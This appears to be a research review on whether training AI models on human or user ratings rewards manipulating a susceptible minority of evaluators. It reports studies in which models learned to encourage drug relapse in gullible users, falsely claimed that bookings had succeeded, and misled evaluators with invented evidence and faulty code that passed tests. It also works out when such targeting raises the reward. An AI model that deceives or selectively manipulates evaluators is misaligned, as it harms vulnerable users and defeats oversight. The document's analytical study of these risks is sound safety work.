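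These numbers are large enough to matter, but a random sample of 1,000 users would have only about an even chance of including anyone with signs of psychosis or mania that week. The rows can't be added together, because one person can appear in more than one. The yearly rate for psychosis or mania could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 3.6%, if they were different people each week.

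OpenAI warns that it has to tolerate some false alarms for its detection system to catch enough real cases. Suppose 500 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 other users will flag about 700 people, or 0.07% of all users. More than 40% of those flags would be false alarms, and the system would still miss 100 real cases.

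Even perfect detection wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition. People had psychosis long before chatbots existed, and distress may lead people to use them. The rates measure how many users show certain signs, not how the conversations affected them. Some of these users may be highly susceptible, and ChatGPT may have done others no harm or even helped them.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for what they call disempowerment potential. The term covers three risks: that a conversation could distort the user's picture of reality, that the user is handing moral judgments to the AI, or that the user is letting it make personal decisions that should reflect the user's own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared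 in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

Some of the patterns they found are much more extreme than anything in a persuasion experiment. Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. Some users called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. Others had it write all their romantic messages, in conversations of 50 to more than 100 exchanges, and seemed to send them with few or no changes. Experiments usually stop after about ten turns, so they may leave out long exposure as well as unusual people.

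The study comes closer than OpenAI's to measuring influence. Problems were more common where users seemed vulnerable, and in a few cases users acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed, or regretted sending messages it had written. But Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. For privacy reasons they analyzed single conversations, so they couldn't follow people over time. If a man told Claude that his neighbors were spying on him and Claude agreed, they couldn't tell whether he had been just as convinced the day before.

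We also can't tell from a rate per conversation how many people are affected. If 1,000 people have 20 conversations each and 20 of the 20,000 conversations are severe, those 20 could come from 20 different people or all from one. The second case would look much more like a susceptible minority.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models around that time, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to them. Different kinds of people may have started giving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.

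A company could test for causation by randomly giving users one of two model versions it was already willing to release, then comparing how often signs of distress appear later. With a starting rate of 0.07%, reliably detecting a 10% relative increase would take just over two million users per version. That is more than academics could recruit, but a small fraction of ChatGPT's users.

### Would people listen outside an experiment?

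In ordinary life people can ignore a chatbot that tries to persuade them, and most do. Chen and colleagues point out that a message first has to reach people, which experiments guarantee. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) likewise describes most research on AI persuasion as measuring attitude change under "enforced exposure".

The most direct evidence on this comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly gave 3,160 people one of three experiences over eight weeks:

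- a chatbot that quietly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes/no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the effects on attitudes are about 1 and 9 points, so the open conversation worked about as well as those in other experiments. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations.

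For economic policy, that seems right. But the average effect may be small either because the chatbot often raised its arguments and they barely worked, or because people rarely talk to chatbots about economic policy and so it seldom came up. If it came up for only one person in ten, and the chatbot had no effect on the rest, the effect on those people would be about 0.34 standard deviations, nearly as large as the effect of the open conversation. Only the first explanation would mean that people resist arguments slipped into everyday chats.

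The result limits how many people could have moved a long way. If we take the estimate at face value and assume the chatbot pushed nobody in the wrong direction, at most 3.4% of people could have moved by at least one standard deviation. For the open conversation, the limit is 36%. A susceptible 1% could still fit within the 3.4% limit, especially on topics people bring to chatbots more often than economic policy.

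Few Americans seem to want political conversations with AI. In a survey reported in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 58% said they were very unlikely to. (Respondents could name more than one source, and 62% of them planned to use Google Search, which often shows AI summaries, so even people who avoid chatbots may get AI's answers without choosing to.)

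Most voters don't reply to AI text messages from campaigns. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that a group supporting a candidate for the state's Supreme Court had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters, and just over 10,000 replied, or about 1%. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign with a reply rate of 1.7%. In OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), a partner at a texting firm estimated that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By that estimate, 0.5% to 2% of the people contacted have anything like the conversations in an experiment. If 1% of the voters contacted have such a conversation and it moves them by 10 points, the average effect across everyone contacted is 0.1 points.

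Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. These figures support that argument when the goal is to win an election, but they are less reassuring about susceptible individuals, because the people who reply aren't a random sample. According to the texting firm, some people talk to its chatbot for hours. They may be lonely, undecided or just enjoying the argument, and nobody has measured how much their views change. Tadepalli suggests that people who volunteer for experiments probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. But payment explains their participation equally well, and strong supporters and opponents of a Massachusetts ballot measure also took part.

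A campaign could measure how a persuasive chatbot affects people who choose to talk to it by randomly giving those who reply either that chatbot or one that only answers practical questions about voting. Ordinary experiments can't pick these people out.

### The people who rate answers

The people whose ratings train AI models differ from the participants in persuasion experiments, and they also differ from each other.

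| | Study participants | Paid annotators | App users who give ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual reason for taking part | Payment | Payment | They wanted help or company |
| Who chooses the topic | Researchers | Usually the developer | The user |
| What they report | Their opinion on an issue | Which answer is better | Whether they liked an answer |
| Personal stake in the answer | Usually small | Usually small | Sometimes very large |

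Paid annotators probably have more in common with study participants than users do, since both annotators and participants do short tasks for money and can stop caring about the topic when they finish. An answer that flatters a user's business plan doesn't flatter an annotator who has no such plan. Annotators also judge many answers, which may teach them to spot common tricks or may make them tired and careless. Persuasion experiments can't show which happens, because each participant has a handful of conversations at most.

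Some evaluators are specialists. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 answers to users in serious mental health situations. The clinicians agreed with each other about whether an answer was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. They are presumably harder to mislead about psychosis than most people, but an answer could still persuade some of them and not others.

App users are the group most likely to include people whom experiments miss. Nobody screens them for attention or writing ability, and someone in a crisis can rate an answer with one tap. Sharma and colleagues found that, in the feedback Claude users chose to give, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. This doesn't show that Claude had influenced those users, who may have just liked hearing that they were right. Because people can approve of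 an answer without changing any belief, those whose opinions move furthest in experiments may not be the ones whose ratings are easiest to raise.

How much a small group of users counts also depends on how often its members rate answers. The 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of heightened emotional attachment would supply 0.15% of the ratings if they rated answers as often as everyone else, and about 1.5% if they did so ten times as often.

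## When would influencing a few evaluators be enough?

Influencing a small share of evaluators can be enough if the model can tell who they are, or if everyone else is almost evenly split between a manipulative answer and an honest one. Otherwise, the other evaluators usually outweigh them. The outcome also depends heavily on how developers combine the ratings, because an average reflects how much each rating changes, while a vote counts only which answer each person picked.

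### Averaged ratings

Suppose evaluators rate answers from 1 to 5, and training favors whatever raises the average. A share q of the ratings comes from susceptible people. Compared with an honest answer, a manipulative one raises each of their ratings by g points. It lowers everyone else's by c points, perhaps because it is less useful or because they notice the flattery. Manipulating everyone raises the average only if

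q × g > (1 − q) × c

Suppose q is 2%, the share of vulnerable users in an experiment by Williams and colleagues that the next section describes. If g is 1 point and c is 0.1, susceptible people add 0.020 points to the average and everyone else subtracts 0.098, so training would discourage manipulation.

Stronger influence over the same 2% wouldn't change this. Each of them would have to raise their rating by more than 4.9 points, but on a scale from 1 to 5 a rating can rise by at most 4. If susceptible people rate answers ten times as often as others, however, 2% of users supply about 17% of the ratings, and manipulating everyone raises the average rating.

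It can also pay if the model manipulates only some people. Suppose it manipulates a fraction t of the susceptible people (the hit rate) and, by mistake, a fraction f of everyone else (the false-alarm rate). The condition becomes

q × t × g > (1 − q) × f × c

| | Gain from susceptible people | Loss from everyone else | Change in average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulate everyone | 0.020 | 0.098 | −0.078 |
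| Manipulate selectively (t = 0.8, f = 0.05) | 0.016 | 0.005 | +0.011 |

The model doesn't need to be very good at recognizing susceptible people. In the second row, about three quarters of the people it manipulates aren't susceptible. With these values of g and c, manipulating people who show a particular cue produces a net gain on average as long as more than 1 in 11 of them are susceptible.

The 0.011-point gain is an average over all conversations, most of which don't change. In the conversations where the model receives the cue, manipulation raises the average rating by 0.17 points. This larger difference is the relevant one for training, which compares answers to the same or similar prompts.

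Rarer groups are harder to target. If one person in 1,000 is susceptible, the hit rate has to be at least 100 times the false-alarm rate, so a model that finds 80% of these people would have to manipulate no more than 0.8% of everyone else.

The cue also has to appear in the conversation. App users rate answers to their own messages, which may reveal that they are lonely or believe in a conspiracy. A paid annotator who rates an answer to a stranger's message gives the model no such cue, because the message is about the stranger. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that training produces more flattery and agreement when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, but they haven't tested this. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) offers some indirect support. It found that models tended to agree with a user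 more when they had a stored profile of that user, although GPT 5.1 didn't.

### Choosing between two answers

Paid annotators usually compare two answers instead of giving scores. Suppose one answer is honest and the other manipulative, and most evaluators are split 50/50 between them. If another 2% always pick the manipulative answer, its share rises to

0.98 × 50% + 2% = 51%

A reward model that fits this 51/49 split gives the manipulative answer a lead of ln(51/49), or about 0.04 points.

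How much training favors the higher-scoring answer depends on the optimizer. To limit over-optimization, developers normally penalize the model for moving away from its original behavior. Shapira and colleagues use the standard result that, with a penalty weight of τ, ideal training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^(lead/τ). The table assumes that the original model gives the two answers equally often.

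| Penalty weight | Odds of the manipulative answer after training | Share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

If the penalty is weak, 2% of evaluators can move a model from doing something half the time to doing it most of the time. Real training only approximates this formula, but it shifts the model's behavior in the same direction.

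If the other evaluators instead prefer the honest answer 60/40, the 2% raise the manipulative answer's share only from 40% to 41.2%, and the honest answer still wins easily. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the trained model would give the manipulative answer less than once in 1,000 times. The system would have to sway about 17% of evaluators for the manipulative answer to win. The 2% can change the winner only when the other evaluators are split more evenly than about 51 to 49.

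Some important contests are close enough for a few votes to decide. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes and uses the same kind of statistical model as most reward models. Removing two carefully chosen votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first. This is less of a concern for training, because a lead that depends on two votes is close to zero and even a strong optimizer would do little with it. Rankings from a test with expert raters and carefully written prompts were more robust to removing votes, possibly because clear questions and knowledgeable raters leave fewer near-ties for a small group to decide.

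Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took many factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies amplified the reward models' existing preferences, making agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The experiment doesn't show whose ratings led the reward models to score agreement higher.

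### Majority votes

Another safeguard is to show each pair of answers to three people and keep the majority choice. If a share q of evaluators always pick the manipulative answer and everyone else always rejects it, the chance that at least two of the three pick it is

3q²(1 − q) + q³

That is about 0.1% when q is 2% and about 10% when q is 20%, so the protection works well only when the susceptible group is small.

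It also depends on everyone else rejecting the manipulative answer reliably. The table keeps the susceptible share at 2%.

| How often the others pick the manipulative answer | One evaluator picks it | A majority of three picks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10% of the time | 11.8% | 3.8% |
| 40% of the time | 41.2% | 36.9% |
| 50% of the time | 51% | 51.5% |

In the last row, the majority vote makes the problem slightly worse because voting strengthens any existing lead, including one that a susceptible minority created.

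### Shared weaknesses

The formula also assumes that evaluators are fooled independently of each other. Suppose instead that one question in 40 is hard to judge, such as a technical question that few people can check, and that 80% of evaluators fall for a manipulative answer on those questions while nobody does on the rest. Each evaluator still picks the manipulative answer 2% of the time, but the majority of three now picks it about 2.2% of the time instead of 0.1%. Adding more evaluators raises the figure toward 2.5%, because the majority of a large panel would get almost every hard question wrong.

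In that case, nearly everyone is susceptible, but only on a minority of questions, so a developer who looked for unusually susceptible evaluators wouldn't find any.

A standard formula estimates how many independent opinions a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine AI models that judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the judges had been independent. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps. Kohli reports 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators,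 which is higher but still indicates substantial overlap.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten AI judges, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when they were unanimous. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. Both papers measure ordinary mistakes, not responses to persuasion. But developers increasingly use AI judges to provide training signals, and an answer that exploits a shared flaw could win the whole panel's approval.

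*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models' preferences for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and found that they differed from the human majority's preferences in 39.4% of evaluations. A language model could therefore get a higher reward for flattery that most people dislike, without influencing any evaluator.

### How much does a strong preference count?

An evaluator who is very impressed by a manipulative answer can still pick it only once per comparison. Suppose one person picks it 60% of the time and another picks it 99.9% of the time. In the usual reward model, the second person's preference is about 17 times as strong, measured as a difference in scores, but it moves the overall vote away from 50% only five times as far. Pairwise comparisons therefore limit how much the most easily influenced evaluators can contribute, because influencing someone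 further has no effect once they always pick the manipulative answer.

The same limit applies to people with strong reasons to object. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example in which 70% of people slightly prefer one answer and 30% strongly prefer another. Even if the minority never picks the first answer, the majority picks it 73% of the time, so it gets about 51% of all choices. The reward model therefore scores it higher, although people would be much better off on average with the other one. The paper shows that, under some assumptions, standard reward learning gives too much weight to uncertain people and too little to confident ones.

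This matters for manipulation because most people might enjoy mild flattery while it harms a minority. Training would then reward the flattery, even though no small group was especially easy to influence. A model trained on pairwise choices usually gains more reliably by influencing many people slightly than by influencing a few people strongly.

Aouad and colleagues propose a different training method, called the Sign Estimator. Standard training is designed to match the percentage of people who choose each answer, while the Sign Estimator is designed only to predict which answer most people choose. They prove that their method recovers the population's average preferences if individual preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. In a test with 200 AI imitations of real survey respondents, it reduced disagreement with the true average preference from 12% to 8%, even though that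 population didn't exactly meet the symmetry assumption.

A small, extremely susceptible group clearly violates symmetry. In the 70/30 example, the Sign Estimator would make the same mistake as standard training, since 51% is still a majority. It would also favor the manipulative answer in the 51/49 contest. The method corrects a bias in how reward models average people's preferences, but it can't detect whether manipulation produced those preferences.

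### Inconsistent evaluators

Careless or undecided evaluators give a small group of easily persuaded ones more influence, because their choices bring the vote closer to 50/50. Suppose 70% of people with a real preference favor the honest answer. If everyone has a real preference, about 29% of evaluators would have to fall for the manipulative answer for it to win. If half of all evaluators choose at random, the split narrows to 60/40 and the figure drops to 17%. If four in five choose at random, it drops to 7%.

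Annotators often seem to be inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for pairs of ratings that the same person had given to nearly identical material. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 56% of these pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Across all annotators, only 20% of the pairs conflicted, so some people with many repeated ratings must have been much more consistent than the median.

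Someone who rates greetings at random may still reject a dishonest argument, so this inconsistency isn't evidence that an evaluator is easily persuaded. But random ratings dilute the judgments of evaluators who notice manipulation.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. The consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. They may have been more careful, but someone who rates every request close to 100 also looks consistent because of a ceiling effect. Filtering for consistency could therefore favor people who rate almost everything as very harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

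Demographic, psychological and political traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so developers couldn't screen for it with a questionnaire about those traits. They would have to measure it by repeating questions.

### Modeling each evaluator separately

People also use rating scales differently. One person may give every decent answer 90, while another rarely goes above 60. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting a line for each person that converts the reward model's score into that person's likely rating. With few ratings, such a line is mostly noise, so the method pulls it toward the average line for everyone. The weight on a person's own data is

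variation between people / (variation between people + error in this person's estimate)

If these two quantities are equal, the result lies halfway between the person's own line and the average.

This method reduced the typical error in predicting people's ratings on PRISM from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100 (8.6%). When Raj tested how well it explained people's choices between answers, most of the improvement came from a minority with unusual rating habits. The method made predictions worse for some reward models built on other base models.

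The reward model picked the answer a person preferred 68.3% of the time both with and without the correction. The correction is an upward-sloping straight line, so it can change the size of the gap between two answers' scores but not which answer scores higher. Calibration can therefore stop people from having more influence on averaged ratings just because they use the ends of the scale, but it doesn't remove a person's preference for a flattering answer that has won them over.

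A more ambitious option is to learn what each person prefers and train the model to satisfy each one separately. This would help people whose tastes differ from the majority's, but it removes the protection that other evaluators provide. In the earlier notation, a fully personalized reward is like a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero. Manipulating a susceptible person increases the model's reward whenever it raises that person's ratings, however rare such people are.

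*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) warns that personalized models will learn to tell users what they most want to hear. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is also manipulative, and that transparency and user control can manage the risks of personalization. Those safeguards may help people who can recognize the manipulation, but they are weaker for someone the model has already persuaded, because that person has no obvious reason to use the controls.

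### Protecting minorities without rewarding manipulation

Developers can also limit the influence of unusual evaluators directly. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe how they did this for a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons:

1. Three to five people independently compare two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better).
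2. The researchers keep the three ratings that agree most closely.
3. If those three still differ by more than 2 points, the researchers discard the whole comparison. Otherwise they use the average.

Suppose the second answer is manipulative and five people rate the pair −2, −2, −1, −1 and 3, with the 3 coming from a susceptible person. The procedure drops the 3, so that person has no influence. If only three people rate the pair, and they give −2, −1 and 3, the procedure discards the whole comparison. The manipulative answer doesn't win, but the reward model isn't trained on the two ratings against it either. If 2% of evaluators are susceptible and always disagree this strongly with the others, the procedure would discard about 6% of comparisons with three raters.

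Wang, Zeng and colleagues discard comparisons with strong disagreement because it suggests that the task was too subjective or that someone missed something important. But the person who disagrees may be the only one who noticed a real flaw. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines this problem in a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, each labeled by three people. With so few labels, a 2–1 split could mean that one person has a different threshold for hatefulness or misread the post. The paper suggests, as a hypothesis, that reward models may have the same problem.

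Taking a median instead of an average involves a similar trade-off. If four evaluators give no weight to flattery and a fifth gives it a weight of 10, the average is 2 and the median is 0, so the median keeps the fifth person's weakness for flattery from affecting the model. But if the weights were for describing images in words and the fifth person were blind, the median would discard a legitimate need.

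In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that a single dishonest evaluator can badly distort some existing methods by exaggerating a preference about something nobody else cares about. They also prove that completely removing the incentive to lie about preferences can, in the worst case, produce a model that achieves only 1/k of the best possible average benefit, where k is the number of evaluators. They propose a median method that gives up a little of that protection against lying and, under further assumptions, approaches the best result as the numbers of evaluators and ratings grow.

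Susceptible evaluators differ from dishonest ones because they report a preference they really have, so a rule that encourages honesty does not correct it. The median still helps when few people share that preference, because it ignores extremes.

Some researchers try to represent disagreement instead of removing it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses several reward functions that together reproduce the share of people who prefer each answer, and proves that developers can remove the most extreme functions without losing much accuracy. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) derives rules that maximize the average benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group. Such a limit would stop a majority from simply outvoting the blind evaluator in the example above.

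The limit works only if the ratings show who is being harmed. Someone who depends on a flattering chatbot may rate it highly and rate an honest one as harmful. A rule that protects whichever group gives the lowest ratings could then require the model to keep flattering that person. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that no training method based on human feedback can be fully representative, robust and practical at once.

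Ratings alone can't separate a legitimate minority preference from a successful manipulation, because in both cases a few people consistently choose an answer that others reject. Developers would need other evidence. For example, they could give a randomly chosen group of evaluators a fact-check of both answers before they choose. If the minority's preference disappears when people see the fact-check, the answer probably won them over with false claims. A preference based on a real need, such as a need for image descriptions, would remain. Flattery that contains no factual claims would also pass this test, so developers would have to ask people later whether the answer had helped them.

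## Have trained models singled out susceptible evaluators?

Trained models have singled out susceptible evaluators in simulations, but apparently nobody has shown this with real people. In the main simulation, a chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so, and gave everyone else ordinary advice. Evidence from real evaluators, and from the best-known failure of a chatbot trained on users' ratings, suggests instead that training changes how a model treats nearly everyone.

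### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. They trained it on ratings from simulated users, repeating these steps until the ratings stopped rising:

1. The model replies to a batch of opening messages that it hasn't seen before. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 of these.)
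2. Another language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers count the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs.
4. The optimizer makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

They did this in four settings, and at first every simulated user gave ratings that could reward bad behavior.

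| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy chat | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Booking assistant | Not hearing that a booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A pleasant experience after trying something risky | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
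| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had mostly behaved well, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

The booking assistant exploited a weakness that all its users shared, since none of them could see the error message. But many people who ask a therapy chatbot about their gambling would presumably rate honest advice more highly than encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a more realistic mix of users.

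### When only 2% of users reward harm

Williams and colleagues call a user "gameable" if a chatbot can win that person's approval by harmful means. In the new version, as few as 2% of users were gameable, and the rest rated replies more sensibly. Each conversation began with notes about the user, much like the memory feature in commercial chatbots. From these notes, gameable users seemed gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed to make their own decisions.

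The model learned to encourage harmful habits in gameable users and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. The effect didn't seem to weaken much when a smaller share of users were gameable.

A language model can learn to do this without planning anything or having a concept of vulnerability. Its reply depends on all the text in front of it, including the notes. Harmful replies earned high ratings only when the notes described someone gullible, so training made them more likely after such notes. Ratings from independent users discouraged harmful replies after other kinds of notes.

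The researchers checked this by changing only the character traits in the notes about a user. They took a model trained with a user group that was 10% gameable and gave it the same message each time, from a man who had stopped using methamphetamine three days earlier and was afraid of losing his job. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it encouraged him to use the drug again. When they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, it praised him for staying clean and suggested other ways to cope.

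The way the researchers chose thumbs-ups may have made targeting easier to learn. If they ranked all users together, gameable users, who made up 2% of the population, could have supplied up to 32% of the thumbs-ups (2% divided by one sixteenth). Susceptible people could be similarly overrepresented in real ratings if those who love a manipulative answer are the most likely to rate it.

### Why general tests missed it

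Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two public tests for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, and one for toxic language. The sycophancy tests check, for example, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, or praises a poem more when the user says they like it. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as before training.

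None of the test questions came with notes about a gullible user in a therapy chat, so they didn't set off the harmful behavior. The researchers compare this behavior to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, ordinary training on ratings created the trigger unintentionally.

Rarity was only part of the problem. Models trained entirely on gameable users often passed the tests too, so the tests were also poorly suited to detecting this kind of harm. Even a better test could miss the harm if it averaged results over all users. For example, if a model encouraged harm in 80% of its conversations with 2% of users, the overall rate would be 1.6%.

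A language model judge could detect the encouragement in therapy chats when given conversations like those used in training. Developers could run this check, but outsiders usually don't have those conversations.

Mixing in safety data or filtering out harmful conversations reduced some of the harm, but not reliably. Safety data could improve a model's test scores without making it much less harmful, and filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

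### Less obvious clues

Singling out gullible users seems easy when they are labeled gullible in the notes, so Williams and colleagues tried four other versions, though with half of the users gameable instead of 2%.

| Difference between gameable and other users | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Favorite color in the notes (red or blue) | The model learned to target faster than with the original notes |
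| A fairly clear difference in the opening message, with no notes | It also learned faster |
| A subtle difference in the opening message, with no notes | It struggled after one message but had no trouble after two |
| None in the opening message, so only the later conversation could reveal it | 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of the others |

The color result shows that a model can use any detail that predicts approval, even a meaningless one, which makes targeting harder to anticipate. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may even have slowed the model down, because its safety training made it more careful with people described that way.

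The model made many mistakes in the last version, which is the most realistic. If only 2% of users were gameable and the error rates stayed the same, it would mislead about 13 other people for every gameable user. Under the example values in the previous section, that would lower the average rating, so training would discourage this behavior. Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to depend on how common gameable users are. The four versions show that a model can pick up on weaker clues, but they don't show that it would do so when only 2% of users are gameable.

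Real clues are probably weaker still. In the color version, the gameable users were exactly those who liked red rather than blue. Real people with the same trait will rate the same reply differently, and one person may welcome flattery one day and resent it the next.

### What the simulation assumes

Williams and colleagues decided in advance that some users would reward harmful encouragement, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist but doesn't measure how common they are. They say that parts of the setup are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails, and that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does.

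The gameable users in the therapy chats also differ from the people whose opinions change most in persuasion experiments. They already wanted to gamble or drink and rewarded the chatbot for approving, so the model didn't have to change their minds. The advice setting is closer to persuasion, because its users were undecided and the chatbot's replies made them more likely to do something harmful. But the researchers tested the 2% version only in therapy chats, so even the simulations don't show a model learning to pick out the people whose opinions are easiest to change.

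### Evaluators the model can't recognize

Williams and colleagues' main qualification is that a model normally has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so training can favor only tactics that work on annotators on average. The exception is annotators who chat with the model themselves.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested anonymous evaluators. They hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages and 10 students to judge computer programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. The evaluators saw outputs from models before and after training, without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgments.

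For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing two easy tests, which stood in for the quick checks people make.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
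| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more correct. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

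The last column comes from comparing each evaluator's error rate before and after training. Wen and colleagues made this comparison because they worried that they might have recruited a few people who were especially easy to fool. The error rate rose for most evaluators in all three cases, and the average rise was statistically significant each time.

A tiny minority of evaluators can't explain the result. In the first row, the average error rate, which also counts correct outputs that people rejected, rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. Nobody can be wrong more than 100% of the time, so if everyone started near the average, more than a quarter of them must have got worse.

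But the check can't show that everyone was affected equally. If the researchers divided 250 questions evenly among 35 people, each person judged only about seven outputs from each model. With so few judgments, an equal rise for everyone would leave about 63% of people with a higher error rate. If the rise were twice as large for half of the people and zero for the other half, the figure would be about 61%, which is practically the same.

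Wen and colleagues also removed some of the most susceptible people before the experiment began. They hired 45 evaluators for the questions and dropped 10 after a training phase, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. The results therefore show that training can produce answers that fool fairly careful evaluators, but they provide little evidence about the people who are easiest to fool. A developer who doesn't screen annotators might see larger effects.

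### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that errors in the training setup probably caused much of the effect. (Micah Carroll also co-led the experiment with simulated users.) They inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. On those questions, the model could only learn to make its answers sound right. The reward model didn't see the passages at all.

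They repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time with complete passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They didn't test the other two setups or repeat the part with human evaluators. When they kept the newer model and left out as much information as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the choice of model seems to have mattered too.

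The original researchers defend the setup in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source, and that many developers cut long texts to save computing power.

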